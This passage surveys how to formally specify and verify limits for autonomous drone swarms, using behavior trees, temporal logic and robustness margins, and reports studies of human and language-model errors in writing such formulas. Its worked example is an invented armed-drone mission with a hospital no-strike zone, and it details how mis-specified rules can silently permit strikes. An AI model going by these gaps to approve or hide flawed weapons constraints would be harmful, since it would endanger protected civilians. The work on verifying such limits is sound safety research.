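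### Generating a tree from a specification

A planner can state the limits formally and have software build a tree that satisfies them, instead of writing a tree and then looking for missing guards. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for limits such as "always, for 45 minutes, at least 500 m away". In *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Dong, Huang and Han (2026) generate trees from five types of STL rule, which can require a robot to keep a condition true, reach a place by a deadline, respond to an event in time, keep revisiting a place, or reach a place and stay there.

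Their software divides the workspace into a finite number of locations and combines them with clocks. A state records where the robot is, how much time has passed and which tasks it has done. The software then computes the winning set W, the states from which the robot can still satisfy every rule whatever its surroundings do. For the rule to keep a condition true, it starts with all the states and deletes those that already break it. It also deletes any state outside this set:

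CPre(W) = {states with at least one action whose every possible outcome is in W}

It repeats this until nothing is left to delete, and handles the other rules similarly. In flight, the tree selects only actions whose every outcome stays in the winning set.

The method looks ahead, unlike the clock guard in the hand-written tree. Suppose the drone must be at a point 3 km away by minute 45. At 25 m/s the flight takes two minutes, so being 3 km away at minute 44 is outside the winning set, and the generated tree would have sent the drone off by minute 43. The hand-written guard would not fail until minute 45, so the return flight would start two minutes too late.

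Dong and colleagues prove that every run of the generated tree satisfies all the rules under four assumptions. First, the robot can wait at any location and makes only finitely many moves in a limited time. Second, the mission is possible from the start. Third, the robot always has some action available. Fourth, its surroundings cannot keep it in one place forever. A fixed-wing drone that cannot hover would satisfy the first assumption only if it could circle within one location. The proof applies to the model of the workspace, so if the map shows a hospital in the wrong place, the drone will avoid that place and could still fly over the hospital.

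The tests were small, covering 30 simulated grid-world scenarios with ten randomised trials each. The robot satisfied all its rules in at least 96% of trials on average in every category of test, but this fell to 86% when the deadline allowed only 10% more time than the shortest route needed. The theorem rules out failures, so either some of those trials broke an assumption or the simulation departed from the model.

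The only physical test was a 192-second indoor flight by a quadrotor in a 4 m by 8 m space. The flight simulated monitoring and sealing a gas leak under six rules, one of which closed a danger zone for 20 seconds. The quadrotor followed all six rules, even after a disturbance pushed it away from a valve where it had to hover for ten seconds.

Generating a tree took about 2 seconds for a 10 by 10 grid and 25 seconds for a 35 by 35 grid. At 100 m per cell, the invented search area would need a 60 by 40 grid, or 2,400 cells, about twice as many as the largest grid tested. That seems manageable for one drone. But 24 drones could occupy those cells in about 10^81 combinations, too many for any computer to list, so a planner could not simply apply the method to the whole swarm. Dong and colleagues leave coordination between robots to future work.

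Matheu, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis*, treat the behavior tree as the specification and use optimisation to compute control commands that provably satisfy it. The guarantee holds only for systems that follow linear equations. The method produces a planned trajectory rather than a program that reacts to events, and they demonstrated it on two control problems.

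Their most useful idea for mission limits is a third truth value, "unknown", for conditions as well as actions. If a drone's position may be wrong by 20 m, a measured distance of 510 m from the hospital doesn't show whether the drone is outside a 500 m limit. An ordinary condition has to return success or failure, and a programmer may choose the wrong one. With three values, the planner can require "true" before the drone acts.

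### State machines and code from a language model

The usual alternative to a behavior tree is a state machine, which keeps the robot in one state at a time, such as "searching", until a specified event moves it to another. At each step, a state machine continues from its previous state, while a tree starts again from the root. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) draws this contrast for a walking robot. A machine with n states needs n(n − 1) transitions if it must be able to switch from any state to any other. Five states need 20 and six need 30, and whoever adds the sixth has to review them all. If a planner forgets one state's transition to "returning", that state has no guard.

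Colledanchise and Ögren favour trees for this reason, although they agree that either format can describe anything the other can. The difference is also smaller than it looks from these numbers, because a designer can group all the working states in a hierarchical state machine and draw one transition out of the group, which does the same job as a guard high in a tree. A state machine also needs no extra node to record that the drone is returning. The choice hardly matters for a mission as small as the example, but trees become more attractive as planners add tactics and move them between missions.

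A planner could also ask a language model to write the mission program from a written order. If the program is ordinary code, its format doesn't require it to check a limit more than once, and the checks may be spread over hundreds of lines. No tool can determine for every possible program whether it always tests the geofence before moving the aircraft. Software can check something similar in a behavior tree by following each action up to the root and listing the guards on the way, if it uses the right definition of "Sequence".

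The model could write a tree instead, using only conditions and actions that engineers have already tested. A checker could then reject any tree with an unguarded action, whether a person or a model wrote it. The checker could not determine whether 500 m was the right distance, or whether the order called for a keep-out geofence or a no-strike zone.

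## Stating limits in temporal logic

A behavior tree determines what a drone does next, whereas temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must hold over a whole flight, whatever program controls the drone. Once a planner has written a limit as a formula, route-planning software, an onboard monitor and an analyst with the flight log can all use the same formula.

### Always, eventually and until

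Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It treats a program's run, or a flight, as a sequence of steps. At each step, basic statements such as "drone 7 is inside the search area" are either true or false. The signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) combine these statements, and four operators add time:

| Formula | Read as | True if |
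|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at the next step |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true now and at every later step |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step, and φ at every step before it |

In *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications*, Rastgoftar (2026) specifies a simulated surveillance mission with seven such formulas. One governs the order in which teams of drones take over from each other. For example, G (phase 1 → X phase 2) means that whenever the swarm is in phase 1, phase 2 comes next. Another formula requires the swarm to cover a set share of the area before the last phase ends. Plain LTL has no deadlines, so a drone can satisfy "eventually home" no matter how late it lands. Rastgoftar therefore adds a time limit to "eventually".

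In signal temporal logic (STL), every temporal operator has a time interval, and the basic statements are comparisons of measured quantities, such as d(p) ≥ 500, where d(p) is the distance in metres from the drone's position p to the hospital's outer wall. G[a, b] φ is true at time t if φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b. F[a, b] φ is true at t if φ holds at one or more moments in that interval. φ U[a, b] ψ is true at t if ψ holds at some moment in that interval and φ holds at every moment from t until then. Only U ("until") is a basic operator, since F[a, b] φ is short for true U[a, b] φ, and G[a, b] φ is short for ¬F[a, b] ¬φ.

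### The example mission as formulas

Suppose each drone has up to 15 minutes to fly home after the search, so that the mission ends after 60 minutes. The limits for each drone are then:

| Limit | Formula |
|---|---|
| Stay inside the area while searching | G[0, 45 min] (b(p) ≥ 0) |
| No attacks after 45 minutes | G[45, 60 min] ¬e |
| No weapon effects within 500 m of the hospital | G[0, 60 min] (e → d(a) ≥ 550) |
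| Armoured vehicles only | G[0, 60 min] (e → c ≥ 0.9) |
| At most six engagements | G[0, 60 min] (n ≤ 6) |
| At most two in any square kilometre | G[0, 60 min] (n_k ≤ 2), for each grid square k |

Here b(p) is how far the drone is inside the boundary of the search area, and it is negative outside. The aim point is a, and the classifier's score is c, with an invented threshold of 0.9. The swarm's total number of engagements is n, and the number in square k is n_k. The statement e is true from the moment the drone commits to an attack until impact, so the rules cover the aim point throughout the attack. The last row also settles whether "any square kilometre" in the order means a square of a map grid or a square drawn anywhere. The last two rows are collective limits, and researchers have devised logics for such rules that count or group drones.

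The third row is a no-strike zone, so it limits the aim point a. A 500 m keep-out geofence would limit the drone's position p instead, as G[0, 60 min] (d(p) ≥ 500). A written order to "keep 500 m from the hospital" could mean either, but a planner writing the formula has to choose between p and a.

"Until" is the operator most likely to surprise a planner. Suppose no drone may attack until staff confirm that an evacuation is over. A planner might write this as ¬e U[0, 45 min] v, where e means that a drone attacks and v means that staff have confirmed. Because "until" requires its second part to happen, this formula is false if confirmation never comes, even if no drone attacks. The planner could instead write (¬e U[0, 45 min] v) ∨ G[0, 60 min] ¬e, which also accepts a flight without any attack. "Until" also requires nothing once confirmation has come, even if civilians return. *Smooth and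 Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) uses this second property to plan a flight in which a quadrotor must stay below 5 m/s until it reaches a charging station and may then fly at up to 10 m/s.

### Robustness margins

A robustness margin is a number that shows by how much a flight satisfied or broke an STL formula. For a comparison such as d(p) ≥ 500, the margin at any moment is d(p) − 500. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its interval and "eventually" the largest. For the keep-out geofence this gives:

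margin = smallest value of d(p) − 500 during the flight

If the limit is a minimum distance of 500 m, a drone whose closest approach was 530 m has a margin of +30 m, and one that came within 480 m has a margin of −20 m. If the recorded positions were never wrong by 30 m or more, the first drone kept the limit.

The margin measures how deep the worst violation was, not how long it lasted. A drone that spent one second at 480 m and one that circled there for ten minutes both have a margin of −20 m. The swarm's margin is that of its worst drone, so a single violation shows up in it, unlike in the averages that Beal proposed for the operator's display. A margin of exactly zero does not in general settle whether a flight satisfied the formula, as Vlahakis, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Agent Temporal Logic Planning via Penalty Functions and Block-Coordinate Optimization*.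 At exactly 500 m, "at least 500 m away" is true and its negation is false, but both have a margin of zero.

Margins are hard to interpret when a formula mixes different quantities. Suppose an aim point cleared its limit by 30 m and the classifier's score cleared its threshold by 0.02. The margin for both rules together is the smaller number, 0.02, which doesn't show how far the aim point was from its limit. Yes-or-no statements cause a similar problem. Since e → q means "not e, or q", its margin is the larger of the two parts. If software scores e as +1 when true and −1 when false, an attack with an aim point 540 m from the hospital gets a margin of −1, the larger of −1 and −10. The sign is right, but the margin understates a 10 m violation. A planner can avoid these problems by giving e a very large score and dividing every other quantity by a typical value.

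### How software plans from a formula

The usual method for LTL is to turn the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks how much of the formula a flight has fulfilled at each step. The automaton for "inspect the bridge, then return to base, and never enter the fence" needs four states: nothing done, bridge inspected, mission complete and fence broken. The software divides the map into cells, pairs each cell with each state, and searches the resulting graph for a path that ends in "mission complete". With 2,400 cells of 100 m, the graph has 9,600 pairs for one drone and about 23 million combinations for two drones planned together. Rastgoftar notes that some planners split the mission into tasks and build only a reduced graph.

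For STL, the software treats the route as the unknown. It has a variable for each drone's position at each time step, equations for how the drone moves, and inequalities for the limits. To stay outside a square fence around the hospital, a drone must be west, east, south or north of it, so the software adds a yes-or-no variable for each side and requires at least one yes. The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. With one step per second for 45 minutes, a single fence requires 2,700 steps × 4 sides × 24 drones = 259,200 yes-or-no variables. Uzun and Açıkmeşe point out that, in the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

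Researchers have two main ways of avoiding this. The first is to replace the optimiser with an SMT solver, which looks for any values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, not the best ones. Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues (2026) compare optimisers with SMT solvers in *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO*. The second is to improve a route gradually by increasing its margin. This is difficult with the ordinary margin, which depends only on the worst moment, so changes elsewhere on the route don't affect it. Uzun and Açıkmeşe use a smoother measure that has the same sign as the ordinary margin but responds to every moment. On a laptop, their software took about 16 milliseconds to plan an 11-second flight for one simulated quadrotor. Vlahakis and colleagues adjust one robot's route at a time and raise the penalty for breaking the formula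 until the violation disappears.

### What "correct by construction" promises

Engineers call a planner correct by construction if every plan it returns satisfies the formula. Paul and colleagues prove this for both of their methods, so if the solver finds an answer, the planned routes obey the rules. The proof assumes that the planner is given every drone's starting position and how the surroundings will change during the plan. It also assumes that the drones carry out the planned commands exactly and follow linear equations of motion, which leave out the way a fixed-wing aircraft turns. Paul and colleagues say that if the motion or surroundings are partly random, a plan can satisfy the formula only with some probability.

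Small departures from the model can use up a margin quickly. If a drone flies its planned commands without correcting its course, a 2 m/s crosswind that the model left out pushes it 30 m off its route in 15 seconds. Real drones correct their course, but then the proof has to cover the controller that does so.

Waqas, Naik and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Function Contracts for Vehicular Mission Planning*, make such assumptions explicit by pairing each guarantee with its assumptions in a contract. The guarantee applies only while the assumptions are true. A contract for the example mission might guarantee that the drone stays at least 500 m from the hospital, assuming its position estimate is accurate to 20 m. If false navigation signals shifted that estimate by a kilometre, the drone could fly over the hospital without breaking the contract. The contract is still useful because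 a commander can read the assumptions before launch and ask who has checked them. However, the method does not accept formulas with one temporal operator inside another, which rules out "whenever the link fails, return within ten minutes".

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the software will find a plan. In tests by Vlahakis and colleagues, a competing solver found no valid plan in 8% to 32% of runs on problems that their own solver handled every time. A commander who sees "no plan found" from such software therefore cannot conclude that the limits are too strict, although an exhaustive solver with enough time can prove that no plan satisfies a formula.

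### How computing time grows

Published tests are far smaller than the example mission. Besides the two 2026 papers, *Swarm-STL* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own planner, which plans for groups, with one that handles each robot separately. The times below come from different computers and tasks, so only the growth within a row is informative.

| Planner | Size of the problem | Time |
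|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues, mixed-integer | 7, 10 and 12 drones | 340, 775 and 1,480 s |
| Paul and colleagues, SMT | 7, 10 and 12 drones | 3.6, 5.7 and 16.5 s |
| Vlahakis and colleagues, linear motion | 10 robots, 21 task groups | 2.4 to 14 s |
| Vlahakis and colleagues, vehicles that must turn | 10 robots, 21 task groups | 183 to 337 s |
| Cheng and colleagues, separate robots | 4, 5, 6 and 7 robots | 0.6, 26, 141 and over 900 s |
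| Cheng and colleagues, four groups | 4 to 8 robots | 36 to 45 s |

Rules that tie drones together add a lot of planning time. In a simulated search and rescue with 12 drones, Paul and colleagues' mixed-integer planner took 277 seconds without such rules and 1,480 seconds with rules on sensing, communication and task assignment. The SMT solver's time rose from 1.7 to 16.5 seconds, but it accepts any valid route, however roundabout. When the mixed-integer planner also had to find short rescue routes, it reached its time limit in every test. Part of the growth in planning time from 7 to 10 drones comes from the test itself, because the larger teams had to plan for eight possible situations instead of four.

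Realistic motion also makes planning slower. Vlahakis and colleagues' planner took between 24 and 75 times as long for vehicles that must turn as for vehicles with linear motion. It was still a large improvement on the group's earlier methods, which had found no solution within 10,000 seconds on the two harder tasks. But the plans covered only 100 seconds, and their average margins were between 0.003 and 0.014 units on a map where robots had to meet within 0.25 units of one another. The margins were small because the planner minimised the robots' effort and needed only a positive margin. For a real drone, a planner would have to require a minimum margin larger than the expected position error.

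Cheng and colleagues keep planning time nearly constant by planning for four groups, however many robots are in them. Their planner also searches for a larger margin, so it solves a different problem from the planner they compare it with. With the margin fixed, their planner needed only 0.42 seconds for four groups. But all members of a group fly the same commands in formation, so six drones in one group could cross the search area together but could not spread out to search it.

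Solving time grows more slowly when robots rarely affect one another. In *Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), robots interact mainly at doors and on a bridge, and the mixed-integer part of the computation took little longer as robots were added. *Hierarchical Temporal Logic Task and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) reports that solving time for four robot arms rose roughly in proportion to the number of tasks when the arms had to hand objects over, and more slowly when they did not. The largest of these tests, in *Efficient Coordination and Synchronization of Multi-Robot Systems Under Recurring Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), had 90 simulated robots, made up of ten copies of one team. Beyond that size, the computer ran out of memory.

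The choice of logic also affects solving time. Paul and colleagues wrote the same two-robot firefighting task in two logics. On a 10 by 10 grid, one version produced 355,000 constraints and took the SMT solver 4.3 seconds, while the other produced 2,400 and took 1.0 second.

In the invented mission, the boundary, the no-strike zone and the target rule apply to each drone individually, so software could plan for each of the 24 drones separately. The limits on engagements and the need to avoid collisions make each drone's plan depend on the others' plans. Long planning times also matter in flight. If new orders arrive and replanning takes 337 seconds, a drone at 25 m/s flies 8.4 km under the old plan, more than the length of the search area.

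### When a satisfied formula means little

A formula of the form "whenever A, then B" is true of any flight in which A never happens, which is called vacuous satisfaction. This is often harmless for the no-strike rule, since a swarm that never attacks harms nobody. But one-way attack drones don't release munitions, so if the software sets e only when a drone releases one, e is never true for a swarm of these drones, and the formula holds even if one dives into the hospital.

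The same problem can affect a test programme. If a swarm must return within ten minutes whenever it loses its link, and the link never fails in 50 test flights, all 50 pass without testing the rule. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a check in which the analyst writes a second formula stating that the condition never arises, here G ¬(link lost), and does not count any flight that satisfies it as evidence. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives a broader definition, under which a formula is vacuous if it contains a part that makes no difference to whether the system satisfies it. A planner can test for this by changing 550 m to 50 km and replaying a simulated attack. If the formula still holds, the distance had no effect on the result.

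A formula can also pass without a proper check when its time window runs past the end of the plan. Suppose a planner wants to give a vehicle's crew time to escape and writes that after any strike on a vehicle, no other drone may strike it for two minutes. The plan ends at minute 45, and a drone strikes at minute 44. Under the definition that Paul and colleagues use, "always" counts as true if its window extends past the end of the plan, so the check would miss a second strike 30 seconds later. Extending the plan by two minutes fixes this.

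The vacuity check cannot detect a protected site that is missing from the map. The full rule is "for every site on the map, no weapon effects within 500 m". If the map includes the hospital but not a clinic, the formula does not cover the clinic, and a strike beside it can have a large positive margin. If the map file is empty, every strike satisfies the rule. Software can refuse to launch with an empty file, but it cannot detect that one clinic is missing.

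Paul and colleagues' planner allows for some uncertainty about sites. It is given the places where emergencies might occur but not which emergencies are real, and it prepares a branch of the plan for each combination. Two sites give four combinations, three give eight and ten would give 1,024. A similar planner could allow for a school that may or may not house a clinic, but not for a building missing from the map.

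Software that checks a flight only at intervals can miss violations between checks. If it checks positions every 10 seconds, a drone at 25 m/s moves 250 m between checks. If the hospital is treated as a single point, the drone could be exactly 500 m away at two successive checks and 484 m away between them. With 40 seconds between checks, the drone could fly directly over the hospital and still pass both checks. Short events are even easier to miss. If a program sets e for only half a second at release and checks happen once a second, the software may never record an attack, and the no-strike rule is then vacuously true.

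For positions, a planner can allow for the gap between checks by requiring extra distance. A drone with speed v that the software checks every Δt seconds is never more than v × Δt / 2 metres from its position at the nearest check. At 25 m/s and one check per second, that is 12.5 m, so requiring 512.5 m at every check guarantees 500 m in between. Uzun and Açıkmeşe avoid most of this extra distance by also checking the formula at the intermediate points that their software already calculates when it simulates the flight. In their quadrotor example, these points are about 0.27 seconds apart, while the software chooses commands at points 2.7 seconds apart. For events, a program can instead keep e true until the next check has recorded it.

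## Whether people can write and read these specifications correctly

Software enforces the formula it receives, so whoever writes or approves a limit has to understand what the formula means. Researchers often assume that people do, and cite readability as a reason to use temporal logic. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None included an experiment in which people other than the authors interpreted the formulas. The few existing experiments suggest that even trained people make many mistakes with short formulas.

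### Mistakes in writing and reading formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested people's understanding of LTL in four rounds. In the first, 90 students on a logic course at a US university wrote questions and answered one another's, and the team chose the most revealing questions for a survey. They then gave versions of the survey to 57 students from the next year's course, to 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, and to 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The formulas described lights on a panel or, in the last round, the parts of a locomotive. The table shows how often people answered wrongly.

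| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a sequence of states satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The first row counts only errors that could be assigned to a particular misunderstanding. The students had already had lectures and homework on the subject, and most of the 29 researchers worked in formal methods, the field that uses such logics to verify systems.

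The most common writing error was to leave out "always". In the example mission, the no-strike rule is G[0, 60 min] (e → d(a) ≥ 550). A planner who forgets the G writes:

e → d(a) ≥ 550

In English, "if a drone attacks, its aim point is at least 550 m from the hospital" sounds like a rule that applies throughout the mission. Translated into temporal logic without a temporal operator, it applies only to the first moment. No drone is attacking at launch, so the "if" condition is false and the formula is true, even if a drone strikes the hospital 20 minutes later.

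A planner can just as easily leave out an inner "always" (G). Suppose headquarters reports a new clinic during the mission. Let r be true only at the step when the message arrives, and let s be true whenever a drone attacks near the clinic. G (r → ¬s) forbids an attack only at the step when the message arrives. To protect the clinic from then on, the planner has to write G (r → G ¬s).

Experts made a different mistake with "eventually". Four of the researchers' answers contained an error like the one below, which comes from a question about a light that is on exactly once. For a drone that may strike exactly once, their formula would be F (s ∧ X G ¬s), where s means that the drone strikes. This formula requires a last strike but permits any number of strikes before it.

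People misread "until" in two ways. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 in the last round thought that "φ until ψ" can be true even if ψ never happens, which is the mistake a planner would make with the evacuation rule in the previous section. Other people think that φ must become false when ψ becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this reading with the correct one. Under the mistaken reading, "no attack until staff confirm the evacuation" would require a drone to attack at the moment of confirmation.

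The participants had no software to test their formulas, and all the students took the same course with the same instructor. Better conditions would probably reduce the error rates. However, Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool will not catch a mistake if the formula and the system it describes are wrong in the same way.

### Finding the harm that a specification allows

A commander who approves a set of limits has to put each formula into English and also judge whether a flight could obey every limit and still do something unacceptable. Siu and colleagues tested a simple version of this judgment with 62 adults recruited from a pool of public volunteers and from formal-methods research groups. Thirteen rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

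Participants judged plans for a capture-the-flag game on a grid, in which blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL specification, and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the specification wins, no plan can obey it, or some plan that obeys it loses. The specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

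On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "every plan wins" each time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

Participants tended to judge valid specifications correctly, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous case to misjudge, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A commander could approve a keep-out geofence in the same way, by picturing a drone that turns back at the boundary but not one that releases a munition just outside it.

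Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little (its rank correlation with score was 0.28). The 13 participants were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. If that pattern holds elsewhere, planning staff cannot use an expert's confidence to decide which formulas to recheck.

The experiment differed from military planning in that the task was new to everyone, participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer on top of a small fee, and wrong answers harmed nobody. Siu and colleagues therefore don't use the scores to predict how well people would check real robots. But the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues describe them as simple compared with the rules that most mobile robots would need.

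The scores look better when people only have to match a formula to a description. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) compared single long formulas with a hierarchical layout, in which a top formula sets the order of subtasks and shorter formulas define each one. The 25 participants, recruited online, all had a scientific or technical background and at least undergraduate education. The formulas described a robot arm sorting blocks, and participants chose which of four English instructions matched each one. They were right 86.3% of the time with the hierarchical layout and 65.0% with single formulas, and took an average of 47.1 and 78.3 seconds respectively.

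These figures exclude five participants because Luo and Liu took their low scores as a sign that they did not understand temporal logic well enough. People like them could end up checking mission limits. Each participant answered four questions per layout, so if those five had answered everything wrongly, the scores for all 25 would be 69% and 52%. The better layout would keep its advantage, but participants using it would still answer almost a third of the questions wrongly.

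The two versions of each task were also not logically equivalent, so layout may not explain the whole difference. Participants preferred the single formula for one task with simple ordering rules. The example mission's limits are already short, separate formulas, so a hierarchy would probably help more in a mission with stages, such as one that may begin only after an evacuation.

### Training, games and diagrams

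Siu and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with Z, another formal specification language, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. This is discouraging for armed forces, which could more easily send planners on a course than give them years of practice.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), a later team that included Siu, tried active learning, in which learners work through problems themselves. They found that validating systems with signal temporal logic (STL) was still difficult, even when people showed their work (*STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*).

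*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tutoring website that asks users to match English sentences to formulas, or formulas to sequences of states. The wrong options are based on known misunderstandings. For example, one is the correct formula with an "always" deleted. A user who picks it sees a sequence of states that shows why it is wrong. After at least five mistakes, the tutor explains the user's most likely misunderstanding.

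By April 2025, about 254 users of the tutor had answered 2,261 questions and gotten 23% of them wrong. The most common error, a missing "always", accounted for 29% of the errors. The users chose between formulas instead of writing them, so their error rate isn't comparable with that of the students, who got 47% of their written formulas wrong. The 23% figure also doesn't show whether people improved as they used the tutor.

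*Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that teaches players to read basic temporal logic. Nobody had yet studied how well the game teaches this, and players would need more practice outside it to write their own formulas.

Diagrams have not made people more accurate than text so far. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, participants were about equally accurate with formulas, English text and decision trees. Most preferred the English text, while some found the trees the easiest format and others the hardest. A planning staff that picks the display its officers prefer may therefore not reduce their errors.

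The participants in these experiments were students, researchers, public volunteers and online recruits. None were reported to be serving commanders, and the tutor collects no information that identifies its users. Officers might do better because they know the missions and have strong reasons to be careful. But few are likely to have studied formal logic, and staff who have seen a system work well many times might be even quicker to approve its specification.

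### When a language model writes the formula

A commander who can't write temporal logic could speak or type the order and let a language model translate it. People read formulas more accurately than they write them, which seems to favour this approach, but the people in Greenman and colleagues' surveys read one short formula at a time. Approving a translation is closer to Siu and colleagues' task, because the commander has to notice what the formula allows.

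Suppose the order is "no weapon effects within 500 m of the hospital at any time during the mission". Each of these translations is a valid formula, so software would accept it without an error message:

| Translation | Mistake | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| G[0, 60 min] (d(p) ≥ 500) | Uses the drone's position p, not the aim point a | A munition released outside the boundary that lands inside |
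| G[0, 60 min] (e → d(a) ≤ 550) | Reverses the inequality | Attacks only near the hospital |
| G[0, 60 min] (e → d(a) ≥ 500) | Omits the allowance for misses and fragments | Fragments within 500 m |
| G[0, 10 min] (e → d(a) ≥ 550) | Shortens the time window | Any attack after ten minutes |
| e → d(a) ≥ 550 | Omits "always" | Any attack after launch |

The model could accompany any of these formulas with the sentence "The hospital is protected throughout the mission." It might base that sentence on the commander's order instead of the formula. The sentence would then match what the commander wanted even if the formula didn't, which could make the error harder to find.

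Researchers have begun to check translations in more detail. *ReasonSTL* (2026) describes a translator from English to STL whose training rewards correct intermediate steps as well as a correct final formula. The checks include whether the model has chosen the right variable and inequality direction, and whether it has correctly interpreted easily misread wording. For example, "rises above" in a requirement does not by itself mean that the formula should detect the moment of crossing.

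The meaning of a translation's accuracy depends on how researchers score it. In ReasonSTL, software compares the formula with a reference answer part by part and accepts numbers within 0.1 of the reference. That tolerance is very strict for a distance of 550 m. But if the planner wanted a classifier score of at least 0.9 and the model wrote 0.85, the translation would pass, and the lower threshold could let the swarm attack many more civilian vehicles.

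A model's accuracy on single formulas also overstates its accuracy on whole missions. If a model had a hypothetical accuracy of 95% on each formula and its errors were independent, it would translate all six of the example mission's limits correctly 74% of the time.

Software can also leave an order untranslated when its confidence is low. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies selective conformal prediction to this task. The method generally uses examples with known answers to set a confidence level below which the software gives no answer. It can keep errors among the remaining answers near a chosen rate, provided that new orders resemble the examples. That condition is most doubtful for a commander's most unusual orders.

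### When a language model directs the swarm

Some researchers leave out the formula and let a language model direct the drones. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, each directing ten simulated drones from a written mission. The models read the drones' positions and other data, chose commands and adjusted them as the mission went on. Each model attempted each mission ten times.

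The most relevant test was an irrigation task in which the drones had to collect readings from three humidity sensors and a temperature sensor. The model then had to switch on the water if average humidity was at most 57% or the temperature was at least 30 °C. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. The rule called for water in about half of the runs, so random guessing would have done about as well. GPT 5.2 tended to irrigate when the rule didn't call for it, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended to leave the water off when it was needed.

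GLM 4.7 made the right decision in all ten runs, so a language model of that generation could apply the rule, and companies have released stronger models since. But the test shows that a model can do the difficult part of a mission, such as sending drones to sensors, and then misapply a rule that one line of code would apply correctly. A commander watching the drones collect the data would have had no warning of the mistake.

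The results for safety were also uneven. When the drones had to form a star with 5 m between them, the best model succeeded in 60% of runs. It also had three collisions across its ten runs, despite standing instructions to avoid them. In a task with a tool for planning how to cover an area, the same model succeeded in only 20% of runs, because it often failed to land and switch off all the drones. A limit given only as an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a separate program can check a limit written as a formula whatever the model does.

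### Checking a formula with its author

Planners can avoid some errors by filling in templates. A form might read "no weapon effects within __ metres of __ from minute __ to minute __", and software would add the "always" and the allowance for misses and fragments. Greenman and colleagues list several existing collections of templates, including one that other researchers derived from hundreds of written robot missions, but did not test whether templates reduce errors.

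Their surveys offer weak evidence that changing misleading words in the language itself can also help. Some students used the operator "after" to join two clauses, as in English, and the specification tool Electrum accepted the result but gave it a different meaning than they intended. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state" in a later round, and their data suggest that this helped.

A template can't prevent someone from choosing the wrong form, such as a keep-out geofence when the commander wanted a no-strike zone. To catch that, software can play back flights for the commander to accept or reject. If φ₁ and φ₂ are two possible meanings of an order, the software looks for a flight that satisfies φ₁ and breaks φ₂, and then for one that does the opposite. For the hospital, two flights are enough:

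1. A drone flies over the hospital and does not attack. The no-strike zone allows this flight and the keep-out geofence forbids it.
2. A drone releases a munition 580 m from the hospital and turns away at once. The munition lands 480 m from the hospital. The geofence allows this flight and the no-strike zone forbids it.

A commander who accepts the first flight and rejects the second wants a no-strike zone, and can say so without reading either formula. If the commander rejects both flights, the order must include both limits.

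*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops this idea for LTL on finite sequences. A teacher labels example sequences and answers questions in ordinary language, and the software uses the replies to search for the intended formula. If each label ruled out half of the remaining formulas, ten labels would be enough to identify one formula among about 1,000. But if the teacher mislabelled 5% of examples, all ten labels would be right only about 60% of the time. The method has not yet been tested with people and does not yet allow for wrong labels.

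The evidence for playback is indirect but encouraging. In Greenman and colleagues' surveys, people made the fewest errors when they judged a specific sequence of states. Commanders would have an easier task because they would compare a flight with their own intention instead of with a formula. But the software can show only flights that distinguish between the candidate specifications it has considered, so if nobody has thought of the clinic, no flight will reveal that it lacks protection.

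Back-translation turns the formula into English so that the commander can compare it with the original order. The program or model that does this should see only the formula, or it could repeat the order instead of describing what the formula means. Simple software can translate the formula with fixed phrases, but the results may be hard to read, as in this example from Prasad and colleagues' tutor: "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". A language model would write a more natural sentence, but it might not distinguish a drone's position from its aim point.

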